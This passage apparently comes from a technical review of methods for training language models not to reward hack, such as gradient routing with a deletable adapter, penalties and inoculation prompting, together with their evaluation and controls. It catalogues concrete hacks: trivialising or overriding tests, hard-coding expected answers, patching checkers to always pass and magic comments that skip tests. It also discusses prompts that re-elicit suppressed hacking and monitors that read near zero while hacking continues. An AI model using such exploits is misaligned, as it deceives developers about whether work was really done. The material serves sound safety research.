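| Model | Seeds | Solve rate | Hack rate, all modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT, quarantine adapter removed | 8 | 79.2% ± 1.0 | 1.6% ± 0.4 |
| The same without anchor rollouts | 3 | 77.8% ± 0.5 | 0.4% ± 0.4 |

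Solving clearly improved, although the size of the gain is less certain. The gain calculated from the table is 19 percentage points, while Ward and colleagues put it at roughly 16 on a version of the task where hacking is impossible.

GRAFT's advantage also depends on the task. When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, it did as well as inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards.

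### Why a missing hack may never have been learned

During GRAFT training, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of rollouts, but constraint removal and problem substitution never emerged. Because the model had not learned to use either of these, removing the quarantine adapter could not remove such a habit.

The rates are consistent with a small effect. The starting model used unflagged hacks in about 2.7% of rollouts, and the deployed GRAFT model used hacks of any kind in only 1.6%, so unflagged hacks fell by at least one percentage point. But the drop could also have occurred because the model solved more problems honestly and so had less occasion to hack.

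The choice of starting model probably contributed to the problem. After training on the same supervised data in *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by overriding the test, so problem substitution would be a held-out mode that no method needed to suppress. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number and never touched the test, so a detector of trivial tests would never flag it.

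The penalty runs show that Qwen3-8B can learn constraint removal, but it did so only after the penalty had removed the advantage of trivial tests. The comparison therefore supports the claim that GRAFT doesn't push the model towards unflagged hacks the way a penalty does, but not the stronger claim that GRAFT removes such hacks.

To support a claim of suppression, the experimenter has to know how often the held-out mode occurs after ordinary training. For gradient routing, the rate with both adapters on then separates prevention from removal:

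| Ordinary training | Both adapters on | Deployed model | Conclusion about the held-out mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | No test of suppression |
| High | Low | Low | The method prevented it |
| High | High | Low | Ablation removed it |
| High | High | High | The method failed |

The held-out modes in the arithmetic task belong in the first row.

### Six small tasks

The table describes the six small tasks Ward and colleagues used to train SmolLM2-135M. The last column gives the share of responses that hacked before training, then the share that hacked without being flagged.

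| Task | Hack | What the detector misses | Initial rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repetitions with other words in between | 0.3% / 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | Use "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Responses without "indeed" | 14.7% / 2.8% |
| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with extra characters, such as commas | 4.7% / 3.3% |
| Answer questions about objects | Use the same four words | Responses whose only such word is "indeed" | 8.0% / 6.4% |
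| Answer questions about cities | Use the same four words | Responses without "indeed" | 3.7% / 1.5% |
| Answer questions for a persona | Use flattering words | Responses without "beautiful" | 3.0% / 2.0% |

In all six, penalties and screening left high rates of hacking, almost all of it in the unflagged form. GRAFT brought both flagged and unflagged hacking close to zero in the deployed model, though that model was often worse at the intended task than one trained with a penalty.

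The penalties failed partly because of how the tasks were set up. Ward and colleagues adjusted the tasks until ordinary training converged on a high rate of the flagged misbehaviour and penalties failed to suppress the unflagged kind. They did not adjust the tasks to favour GRAFT, and they acknowledge that they have not measured how often penalties fail this way in practice.

The object task is the most likely to meet the condition for a valid test, because ordinary training there led the model to use both "indeed" and "actually" often. There were also unflagged hacks for ablation to remove in the tasks where the model used them throughout GRAFT training. In tasks where the model came to use only the flagged form of hacking, a rate of zero for the unflagged form is as uninformative as it is in the arithmetic task.

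Even the object task has weaknesses. Each distinct word earns 0.1 points, up to 0.3, so a response with both "indeed" and "actually" earns more than one with "indeed" alone. The detector flags the response with both words because it contains "actually". If the model often combined the words, the method received many labelled examples containing "indeed", the held-out word. The two words also have the same function in a sentence, so generalising from one to the other is a very small step.

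### Random misses and a reversed blind spot

The recall sweep described earlier lowered recall from 100% to 10% by adding random misses. It did not enlarge the detector's blind spots, so GRAFT's good results in that sweep do not show that it works when they are larger.

The comparison with penalties at low recall is also somewhat unfair, because the penalty stayed at 2 points throughout the sweep. At 10% recall, a flaggable hack therefore lost only 0.2 points on average, while a full hack gains 0.3 points in the three tasks with "indeed" and its companions and between 0.7 and 1 in the others. Hacking still increased the reward on average, even in the form the detector could flag. A penalty of 20 at that recall would have restored the original average deduction, although such large and rare penalties might have destabilised training.

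Swapping the flagged and unflagged forms is a more severe test of blind spots. After the swap, GRAFT still mostly worked in the city and persona tasks, but not in the addition task, where the hack rate was about 60%. Ward and colleagues attribute the successes to the detector still being able to flag a substantial share of hacks.

That share has to be measured during training because a low initial share doesn't mean GRAFT will fail. In the original addition task, the detector could flag 81% of the initial hacks. After the swap, it could flag far fewer, perhaps only 19% if responses rarely combined the words. But in the object task, GRAFT succeeded even though the detector could flag only 20% of the initial hacks.

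The difference may come from which hack the model learns. On the addition task, ordinary training converged on responses containing "indeed", the form that the original detector flagged. After the swap, the detector missed that word, so the quarantine adapter probably received few flagged examples. On the object task, the model also learned to use "actually", which the detector did flag. If this is right, GRAFT is least reliable when the detector misses the hack that the model is most likely to learn.

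### A new hack in a new environment

Ward and colleagues also tested the models from the arithmetic task on two sets of programming problems, with solution and test files laid out as before. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the GRAFT model, with both adapters on, mostly hacked by replacing the tests with trivial ones. The environment was new, but the detector had flagged this hack throughout training.

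On LeetCode problems, the most common hack was to hard-code the visible test's expected answers. This is impossible in the arithmetic task, where each prompt has only one instance to solve, so the detector never flagged an example of it.

| Model | Responses that hard-code the answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% |
| No intervention | 31.2% ± 1.4 |
| Reward penalty | 28.8% ± 10.3 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 30.8% ± 4.5 |
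| GRAFT, quarantine adapter removed | 7.6% ± 0.4 |
| Both adapters updated on every target rollout, then one removed | 19.1% ± 4.7 |
| Anchor training only | 7.2% ± 0.3 |

This result passes the test that the arithmetic task failed. Ordinary training raised the rate of hard-coding, the model showed this behaviour with both adapters on, and ablation removed it.

The main alternative explanation is the anchor rollouts, which also came from LeetCode problems. But the version without routing had the same anchors and still hard-coded in 19.1% of responses, so routing seems to have contributed. However, the version without routing had only three seeds, and the gap is about 2.4 standard errors.

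Ward and colleagues tried five further prompt variants that differed more from the training prompts. Hard-coding persisted in only one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the model with both adapters on hacked at about the same rate as the starting model, so there was no added hacking for ablation to remove.

Penalties can also generalise in this way when the detector covers every hack in the training task. *Countdown-Code* used such a detector to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an arithmetic task. Larger penalties reduced hacking on HumanEval from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and on LeetCode problems from 14% to 3%. Those hacks were mainly hard-coded answers, which the penalty had never targeted. Ward and colleagues' penalty used a partial detector and left hard-coding almost as frequent as it was under ordinary training.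 The two studies used different models and graders, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a penalty teaches honesty only if the model can't avoid it by switching to another hack.

### Checking that unwanted behaviour would spread

Two other groups held out kinds of misbehaviour to test whether training a model to misbehave in some ways leads it to misbehave in others. Experimenters need to show that misbehaviour spreads in this way before they can test whether a method prevents it.

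In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases of reward models, the models that score responses during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing all 52 biases, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The other five included a preference for adding a rhyme about the task after a requested poem.

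They measured how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity. For the five held-out biases, this rate rose from 17% ± 4 in the original model to 20% ± 2 after training on the documents, 34% ± 3 after supervised training and 45% ± 3 after reinforcement learning. In a control run without the documents, the final rate was only 20% ± 2. Two other choices of held-out biases gave qualitatively similar results.

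This design shows more clearly than the arithmetic task that the model acquires the held-out behaviour, but it is weaker at keeping information about that behaviour out of training. The documents described the five held-out biases, so the model was trained on information about them even though the reward did not target them. A manual review also found a few examples of these biases in the supervised data that a filter had missed. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without supervised training, and the behaviour still spread to the held-out biases. But they did not filter the reinforcement-learning rollouts, so the model could receive reward for responses that combined a trained bias with a held-out one.

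In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the spread to held-out biases depends on the training method. They used Llama 3.3 70B and again held out five biases. Training on pairs of better and worse responses led the model to exploit the held-out biases, while supervised training on high-reward responses alone did not. A mitigation tested only with supervised training could therefore have appeared to work even if it had no effect.

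The choice of model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35% of the held-out problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25%, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. A test of suppression with ordinary prompts would therefore need GPT-OSS-20B, because Qwen3-32B rarely uses the held-out exploits under those prompts.

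Some held-out types of misbehaviour also take longer to appear. In a later experiment with 14 training types and 10 held-out ones, EleutherAI found no successes for four of the held-out types until the average rate across all types reached about 1%. By the end of the measurements, the model exploited those four types in 44% of attempts. Stopping early would have made it look as if the model does not learn them.

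### How different a held-out mode must be

There is no agreed threshold for how different a mode must be to count as held out. EleutherAI's later split has no exploit type in common between training and testing, but the group acknowledges that the two sets are very similar in style, format and genre. Some pairs are close to being the same trick:

| Exploit in training | Held-out exploit |
|---|---|
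| Put a magic token in a comment so that the checker skips the tests | Put a different magic string in a comment so that the checker skips the tests |
| Read the expected answers from a file | Read the expected answers from a helper module |
| Patch the checker's comparison so that it always returns True | Supply a validation function that always returns True |

Each problem also comes with a hint about its exploit. A model could therefore do well on the held-out types by learning the single habit of following hints about the checker. That is still generalisation, but it wouldn't help with a hack that has no hint.

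How much the held-out modes should differ from the flagged ones depends on the claim being tested. Holding out "indeed" is appropriate for testing whether a keyword list is missing synonyms. Testing a claim about hacks that nobody has foreseen requires held-out modes that work by a different mechanism. An experimenter could group EleutherAI's exploits by mechanism, for example into reading leaked answers, triggering a bypass and controlling the check itself, and then hold out a whole group. As a further check, the experimenter could train a simple classifier on only the flagged modes. If it also recognises most of the held-out hacks, the flagged examples already contained much of the information about them.

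The failure in the addition task is a reason to repeat any such test with the detector flagging different kinds of misbehaviour. In the arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues tried only a detector that flagged trivial tests, the hack that ordinary training converges on. A detector that flagged only constraint removal would miss that hack, which would make the test of GRAFT much harder.

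## Testing the model in the form that would be deployed

The hack rates logged during training come from a version of the model that nobody will deploy. Under GRAFT, the target rollouts come from the model with its quarantine adapter switched on. In the arithmetic task, the model often hacked with the adapter on but almost never without it. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering also inflate the logged rate, because both push the model towards hacking only during training.

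With other methods, the training data can make the model seem to hack less than it does. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment described earlier, a filter had removed every hack from the training responses, but the trained model still hacked more often than before training. Training also usually returns to each problem several times, so the model may stop hacking on a problem only because it has learned the answer.

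The log is also a poor guide to when to stop training. Ward and colleagues found that in some of the six small tasks, the deployed model's hack rate fell only after the training reward had levelled off. A developer who stopped when the reward levelled off would have shipped a model that still hacked.

### How to run the test

A deploy-time evaluation measures the exact model that would ship:

1. Remove every training-time aid, including the quarantine adapter, the inoculation prompt, the steering vector and the detector.
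2. Use prompts that the model did not train on, in the format that users will send.
3. Leave the loophole open.
4. Score the responses with a target grader that played no part in training.
5. Report task success beside the hack rate.

If the developer closes the loophole, every model gets a hack rate of zero. An ordinarily trained model should therefore be tested on the same prompts, to check that they still lead to hacking. Task success, by contrast, is best measured on a copy of the task with the loophole closed, as in the run_tests() and arithmetic experiments, because an open loophole lets the model avoid solving the problem.

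For their largest model, Ward and colleagues set the quarantine adapter's output weights to zero and merged everything into an ordinary Qwen3 checkpoint. They therefore tested the same file a developer would deploy.

### A broken model has a perfect hack rate

These invented figures show why the hack rate is not enough on its own:

| Model | Solves honestly | Hacks | Fails honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
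| Starting model | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Ordinary training | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Effective treatment | 45% | 3% | 52% |
| Broken model | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ranked by hack rate alone, the broken model comes first.

Deleting part of a network can easily produce such a model. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to a removable region. Deleting the region raised the model's prediction loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The virology result alone would have looked like successful removal. The effect became specific to virology only after 32 steps of repair training on ordinary text. After further training on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

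Smaller losses of ability require comparing models at equal performance. Shilov and colleagues tested whether their routed model was bad at Spanish only because it was a worse model in general. They compared it with earlier checkpoints of a model trained on filtered data that were equally good at English, and the routed model still knew less Spanish. A developer could compare hack rates in the same way, using a checkpoint that solves as many problems as the treated model.

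### Anchor updates

The damage occurs because the deployed configuration may never have run during training. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their reinforcement learning approach requires the model to behave coherently after ablation, which models do not always do.

Later methods run the deployed configuration during training instead of repairing it afterwards. In the main experiment of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 80% of general-data batches ran with every removable module switched off. GRAFT's anchor updates have the same purpose, and on the arithmetic task they accounted for 64 of the 1,088 rollouts in each step.

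Anchors take little compute but can be hard to obtain. They update only the retained adapter, so a loophole in the anchor environment would train hacking directly into the weights that will be deployed. In reinforcement learning, each rewarded hack also makes the next one more likely, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of transcripts has no such feedback. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers might use easier environments as anchors, since it may be possible to verify that those have no loopholes.

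Leaving the anchors out made no significant difference on the arithmetic task, though Ward and colleagues suspect it would in longer runs. It was much more harmful in the six small tasks, where performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two and below the untrained model's level in another. Average hack rates stayed about as low as with anchors, so measuring only hacking would not have revealed the damage.

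Anchors of this kind may not help if the model never practises the intended task. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model couldn't easily tell which prompts rewarded copying the list, so it copied on all of them and did not learn to sort. GRAFT could not correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

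### HumanEval and LeetCode before and after ablation

The results of the arithmetic-trained models on programming problems show how much the choice of configuration matters. These figures cover every kind of hack, whereas the earlier LeetCode figures covered only hard-coded answers. Each ± is a standard deviation across eight seeds.

| Model | HumanEval, hacks | HumanEval, task score | LeetCode, hacks | LeetCode, task score |
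|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% ± 7.7 | 67.0% ± 7.6 | 39.6% ± 15.1 | 27.2% ± 5.3 |
| GRAFT, quarantine adapter removed | 1.2% ± 0.5 | 68.9% ± 2.1 | 9.9% ± 1.0 | 31.3% ± 1.7 |

The task score is the share of problems solved on HumanEval and the average share of hidden tests passed on LeetCode.

With the quarantine adapter on, GRAFT appears to have made the model much worse. After the adapter is ablated, hacking returns to roughly the starting model's level, and task scores are slightly higher than the starting model's. The deployed model still hacks on about one in ten LeetCode responses, so ablation removed the hacking that training added but left most of what was there before.

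The HumanEval result is less certain than its averages suggest. A standard deviation of 7.7 around a mean of 8.7 implies that hacking hardly carried over in some of the eight runs, so ablation had little to remove in those runs. Training on the anchor problems alone was also a better way than GRAFT to get a good programming model. It gave task scores of 75.1% on HumanEval and 46.4% on LeetCode without raising the hack rate, although it improved arithmetic only slightly.

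The effect also depended on the prompt. Hard-coding persisted in only one prompt variant, where Ward and colleagues measured a rate of 40.6% on LeetCode with both adapters on, compared with 12.3% for the starting model.

In the other four variants, ablation had almost no added hacking to remove, yet it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. This is probably because unflagged rollouts train both adapters, so some of the skill the model gained ended up in the adapter that developers delete. In the original format, ablation may have hidden this loss by also turning hacks into honest attempts, some of which succeeded.

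### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model can pass a test with neutral prompts and still misbehave with others. Much of the evidence comes from using inoculation prompting against emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave far more broadly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used inoculation prompting while training models on insecure code and found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out the broader misbehaviour.

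The prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour are hard to guess. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation to suppress a Hitler persona that a model had learned. The original training prompt brought the persona back. So did prompts that shared only a few words with it, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means nearly the opposite.

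These findings also point to a limit of standard deploy-time tests. Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the evaluations behind this figure ran without the training prompt. Leaving the prompt out is right for testing ordinary use, but it could miss misbehaviour that appears only with certain prompts.

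*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recovering more of the suppressed behaviour also produced internal activations closer to those of the inoculation context, measured before the model began its response. A developer looking for such prompts could therefore rank candidates by this similarity and test the closest ones first.

### Telling Qwen3-32B to hack

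GRAFT deletes some of the trained weights, whereas removing an inoculation prompt leaves them all in place. Ward and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to test whether deleting weights makes the behaviour harder to bring back. Half of the training transcripts contained hacks, which other models had produced under a prompt asking for them. The prompt tells the model that it is an authorised tester and must not solve the task in the intended way. Ward and colleagues removed this prompt from the training data and reintroduced it for the test.

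The trained model then attempted 99 held-out tasks, with up to 64 turns for each. A judge model, gpt-5.4-nano, scored every transcript for hacking. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the task's own checks and the judge did not flag it.

The GRAFT model never hacked under this prompt, while the untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about as often as the untrained one. Filtering kept hacks out of its training data but did not change Qwen3-32B's existing tendency to hack on request. GRAFT removed that tendency as well. Ward and colleagues also read transcripts by hand and found only honest attempts, so the judge is not the only evidence that the GRAFT model didn't hack.

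The GRAFT model matched the filtered model's rate of correct solutions, so it wasn't completely broken. However, it made an honest attempt at every task, while the filtered model did so on only about 70%, so the GRAFT model succeeded less often per honest attempt. That doesn't necessarily make it the weaker model, because the filtered model may have hacked mainly on tasks it couldn't solve.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be undesirable if it ignores an explicit instruction. They present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency. The experiment did not hold out any hack mode, because the labels were a random sample of the hacks.

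Testing without the prompt is closer to ordinary use, and there the result is unclear. GRAFT had one of the lowest hack rates, but every method stayed below roughly 5% except ordinary training and training that left out only the labelled hacks.

### What 99 tasks can distinguish

The usual confidence interval fails when a model never hacks during the test. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, and both are zero, so it implies that the true rate is exactly zero. More generally, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually far too narrow for small evaluations, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred test items.

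The Wilson interval works better. For an observed rate p among n tasks, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. If p is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{2.71}{99 + 2.71} \approx 2.7\%$$

For 30 hacks in 99 tasks, the interval is 23 to 38%. The difference between GRAFT and the other two models under the hacking prompt is therefore far too large for the choice of tasks to explain. But the GRAFT result is also consistent with a true hacking rate of 2%. Lowering the upper limit of GRAFT's interval to 0.1% would take about 2,700 tasks with no hacks.

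Small differences are much harder to detect. Two hacks in 99 tasks give an interval of 0.7 to 5.9%, and five give 2.5 to 10.0%, so the intervals overlap widely. A developer would need nearly 600 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true hack rates of 2% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level.

Running a task several times adds less information than running several different tasks. Without the hacking prompt, Ward and colleagues ran most models four times on each of 99 tasks, for 396 attempts per model. If a model always hacks on the same few tasks, those attempts are little more informative than one attempt per task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related test items. Ward and colleagues avoid overstating their precision by averaging the attempts at each task before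 they compute the interval.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, because each Qwen3-32B result comes from a single seed. The smaller models give some reason to expect little variation after ablation. Their hack rates on LeetCode varied by 15 points between seeds with both adapters on, but by only 1 point after ablation. Another Qwen3-32B run would be needed to check whether it also ends at zero.

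## Controls that show what caused the drop

A low hack rate in the deployed model shows that something in the training reduced hacking, but not that the detector or vector found the behaviour. The same procedure may also delete half of the trained parameters, add practice on honest problems or withhold a share of the updates, and any of these can make hacking rarer. To separate the causes, an experimenter repeats the training with one component removed or replaced by an uninformative version. If hacking falls just as far, that component wasn't necessary for the reduction.

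| Control | What the experimenter changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo direction | Builds the vector from pairs with an unrelated contrast | Any meaningful direction would have worked |
| Random direction | Draws the vector at random | Any direction at all would have worked |
| Shuffled verdicts (a recommendation) | Gives the same number of flags to randomly chosen rollouts | Redirecting that many updates was enough |
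| Ablation without routing | Trains both adapters on every rollout, then deletes one | Deleting trained parameters was enough |
| Equal parameter counts | Gives the compared models the same number of parameters | The treated model had less room to learn the hack |
| Simple baseline | Uses a standard technique such as early stopping | The problem didn't need a special method |

### Four injected hacks per batch

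wassname's first attempt at vector-based routing would have been convincing without a placebo. The run_tests() task would have taken more than 40 hours on the one graphics card available. To make the model start hacking sooner, wassname added about four ready-made hacks from another source to each batch for the first 30 steps, alongside some 28 rollouts of the model's own. This cut the run to 5 hours. The batches contained no ready-made clean solutions to match.

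| Direction used for routing | Hack rate of the deployed model |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.323 |
| Hacking versus solving | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |

The vampire direction has nothing to do with cheating at code, yet it eliminated hacking just as completely as the real one. wassname traced this to the injected samples. The router could have succeeded without recognising hacks at all:

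1. Another source wrote the injected samples, so they differed from the model's own rollouts in more than their content.
2. Every injected sample was a hack. Before training, the model hacks or tries to hack in about 0.09% of its own responses, so 28 of them contain about 0.025 hacks on average. More than 99% of the hacks in the first batches were therefore injected.
3. A direction that merely responded to the foreign source would have flagged nearly all the hacks and hardly anything else.
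4. The router sent those samples to the quarantine adapter, which learned to hack. After the injections stopped, absorption could keep the model's own hacks there too.
5. Deleting the quarantine adapter removed the hacking.

wassname suggests that the contrast between vampires and werewolves picks out the foreign samples because almost any meaningful contrast can line up with whatever stands out most in a model, often what it was most recently trained on.

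Information about which samples were hacks leaked through the data, even though no detector passed a verdict to the router and wassname fixed the vector in advance. wassname had chosen the injected samples because they were hacks, so their origin worked as a label. In the first batches, a sample's origin alone gives about 98% of the information about whether it is a hack. A developer facing an unknown hack would have no such samples to inject.

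The earlier bound on leakage through a vector does not detect this fault. It limits how much information about hacking the example pairs can add beyond what is in the rollouts, and here the rollouts already contained almost all of that information.

Adding four clean solutions from the same source would have broken the link between the source and hacking, because a direction that tracked the source would then have flagged as many clean samples as hacks. Another option is to start from a checkpoint saved when the model first hacks, but routing cannot affect the weights that store what the model has already learned about hacking by then.

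### What a random direction leaves open

The random direction is harder to interpret than the placebo. It reduced hacking from 0.323 to 0.094, so even a meaningless vector produced most of the effect. If the 0.094 comes from a single evaluation on 32 prompts, it represents three hacks, and chance could explain the difference from zero (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24).

Both directions built from pairs also lay inside the subspace that the adapters work in, but the random direction did not. In a space with d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction, or 0.02 if d is 2,500. It therefore captures little of any particular difference between rollouts, so it is easy to outperform.

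*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about the mechanisms behind models' explanations of themselves, uses two stricter controls. One is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that it points where activations vary. The other is a direction fitted with the same procedure as the real one, but on examples whose labels have been shuffled. The paper calls the shuffled-label control the stricter of the two, because it shows what the fitting procedure produces without the information of interest, and reports that this was the control that discriminated.

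For a routing vector, the equivalent would be to toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its hacking and clean solutions. The topics and writing styles stay the same, but any difference between hacking and clean solutions that the pairs share mostly cancels out. With 20 pairs, this shared component shrinks to about 1/√20, or 22%, of its original size.

### Shuffled verdicts at the same flag rate

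To test a label-based method, an experimenter can shuffle the detector's verdicts. The control run flags as many rollouts at each step as the real run did, but chooses them at random. If the deployed model still hacks less, masking that many updates was enough to cause the drop, regardless of which rollouts were flagged.

This control is a recommendation. The nearest reported experiment, from Wong and colleagues, used a simulated detector with 50% accuracy. Its verdicts contain no information about hacking, but it flags half of all rollouts. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, a simulated detector with 90% accuracy flags only 10.8% of all rollouts. The two runs therefore differ in how often the detector intervenes as well as in how accurate it is.

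The shuffle should also move flags only between rollouts with the same reward. In the group of eight rollouts used earlier, the detector flags one hack with a reward of 3.5. A flag placed at random among all eight would land on a wrong answer half the time. Under GRAFT, that would raise the average of the unflagged rewards from 1.79 to 2.21 and change every advantage in the group. If the flag can land only on the four rollouts that earned 3.5, the average stays at 1.79, and the shuffle changes only which of those four the program withholds from the retained adapter. Half the time, the withheld rollout is a correct solution.

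*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) already uses shuffled labels as a control. Its control runs have the same prompts, data order, optimiser and number of updates as the real run, and differ only in the labels. A stricter version also keeps the overall mix of answers fixed while changing the label on half the prompts. *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), a paper on object detection, keeps the gradients and their weights but sends them to random destinations. Subtracting the random-routing result reduced one measured difference between related and unrelated object categories only from 0.0197 to 0.0170, so most of the difference depended on the learned destinations.

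### Deleting an adapter without routing

Ward and colleagues tested a version of GRAFT without routing, training both adapters on every target rollout. It solved as many arithmetic problems as the full method, but its hack rate was about 22%, compared with 1.6% for the full method. This difference is the best estimate of what routing contributed.

The larger gap between GRAFT and ordinary training is a poor estimate of routing's effect, because more than half of that gap appeared even without routing. Ward and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for different methods, and it was three times as high in ordinary training as in GRAFT and its variants.

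When a prompt asked for hacks on the agentic tasks, the Qwen3-32B control without routing hacked on roughly 80% of tasks, averaged over deleting one adapter or the other. The untrained model hacked on about 30% and GRAFT on none. Deletion alone therefore left a model that hacked far more often than it had before training. This would be expected if both adapters had learned the behaviour, since deleting either leaves the other in place.

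When that prompt was absent, the control without routing also rarely hacked, and it found more correct solutions than GRAFT. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that routing helped in ordinary use.

### Matching size and other settings

A deployed model with half its trained parameters removed may hack less simply because it has less capacity to learn anything. Comparing GRAFT with a version that lacks routing controls for this. Both adapters are the same size (28.3 million parameters each in Qwen3-8B), so the two deployed models have the same number of trained parameters, and size cannot explain the gap between their hack rates.

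wassname's comparison of initialisations matched only the parameters in training. All five versions trained the same number, but the two with an adapter to delete lost half of them before deployment. Those two also ran for 30 steps instead of 40. The sign-reversed run described earlier is therefore the fairest comparison for the real direction, since both the size and the number of steps were the same.

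A control can also remove too much to show what caused the drop. Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a network that sorts images into 100 classes, with half of the classes assigned to each part of the network's internal representation. They also used a penalty that pushes the representation's values towards zero. Together, routing and the penalty separated the two sets of classes sharply and reduced accuracy. The comparison network had neither, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. Cloud and colleagues report that brief further tests, whose results they do not show, suggest that routing caused both effects.

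### Early stopping in the gridworld

A complicated method may beat a simple one only because the experimenter used the simple one badly. This criticism applies to the original gridworld experiment, in which a policy had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In supervised episodes, the policy earned 1 point for reaching the diamond and lost 1 for reaching the ghost. In all other episodes, it earned 1 point for reaching either.

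Independent researchers reran the experiment and found that the penalty baseline did well at first, then deteriorated as the policy learned to exploit the unsupervised episodes. The original comparison trained for a fixed number of steps, so it measured the baseline after its peak. For the rerun, the researchers held out up to half of the supervised episodes from training and kept the checkpoint that scored best on them.

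With this form of early stopping, the baseline performed about as well as gradient routing across most levels of supervision. When only 1% of episodes had supervision, its peak was slightly lower than the best routing result. For the other levels, the researchers read the routing results off a published graph and left out the confidence intervals, so small differences are uncertain. Even so, the result weakens the earlier claim that routing needs far less supervision than the alternatives.

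Early stopping assumes that the holdout episodes represent the situations in which the policy will run. That is reasonable in the gridworld, where a random subset of episodes has supervision. Because the policy can see whether an episode has supervision, the holdout episodes have to look unsupervised. Otherwise, the policy could behave well on them and cheat elsewhere. If a detector misses a whole hack mode, a holdout built from its verdicts misses that mode too. Early stopping would then select the checkpoint with the fewest flagged hacks, which might be one that had switched to the undetected mode.

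The critique also leaves open whether the two methods work the same way. Early stopping keeps a policy from before the exploitation became established, while routing produces a separate module that the developer can delete.

### Several runs for each control

A control run only once can mislead in either direction. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems with a visible test whose answer the model could hard-code. For two of their penalties, they cut the model's reasoning short, sampled answers from that point, and lowered the reward if the model had already settled on its final answer. They cut the reasoning at five points for one penalty and at a single point for the other.

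Each version ran with three seeds and otherwise identical settings. With five cuts, the final hack rates were 15.6%, 88.3% and 93.8%. With one cut, they were 9.4%, 13.3% and 93.0%. A researcher who ran each version once could have found either one far better, depending on the seeds.

Zhou and Tao point out that even if all three runs of one method hack and no runs of the other do, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.1. With four runs of each method, the same perfect split would give 0.03. Most of the controls described so far had three runs or fewer.

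Zhou and Tao also show the value of a run without a detector. Their activation probe gave scores near zero from the first recorded training step, which could have been mistaken for success. But models trained against it hacked in 95 to 97% of rollouts, compared with 98% in the run without a detector. The probe had passed its initial test when it read the end of the model's code. During training it read a later token, after an added question about honesty, where its scores were always close to zero, so the penalty had almost no effect.

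### A preregistered contrast between two test suites

The most careful causal comparison comes from a study of faulty tests, not detectors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 basic Python problems from the MBPP collection. In one set of runs, the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, which are "leaky" in that they accept some wrong programs. In the other set, it had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem instead. Both sets used the same problems, the same five seeds, 400 steps and otherwise identical settings.

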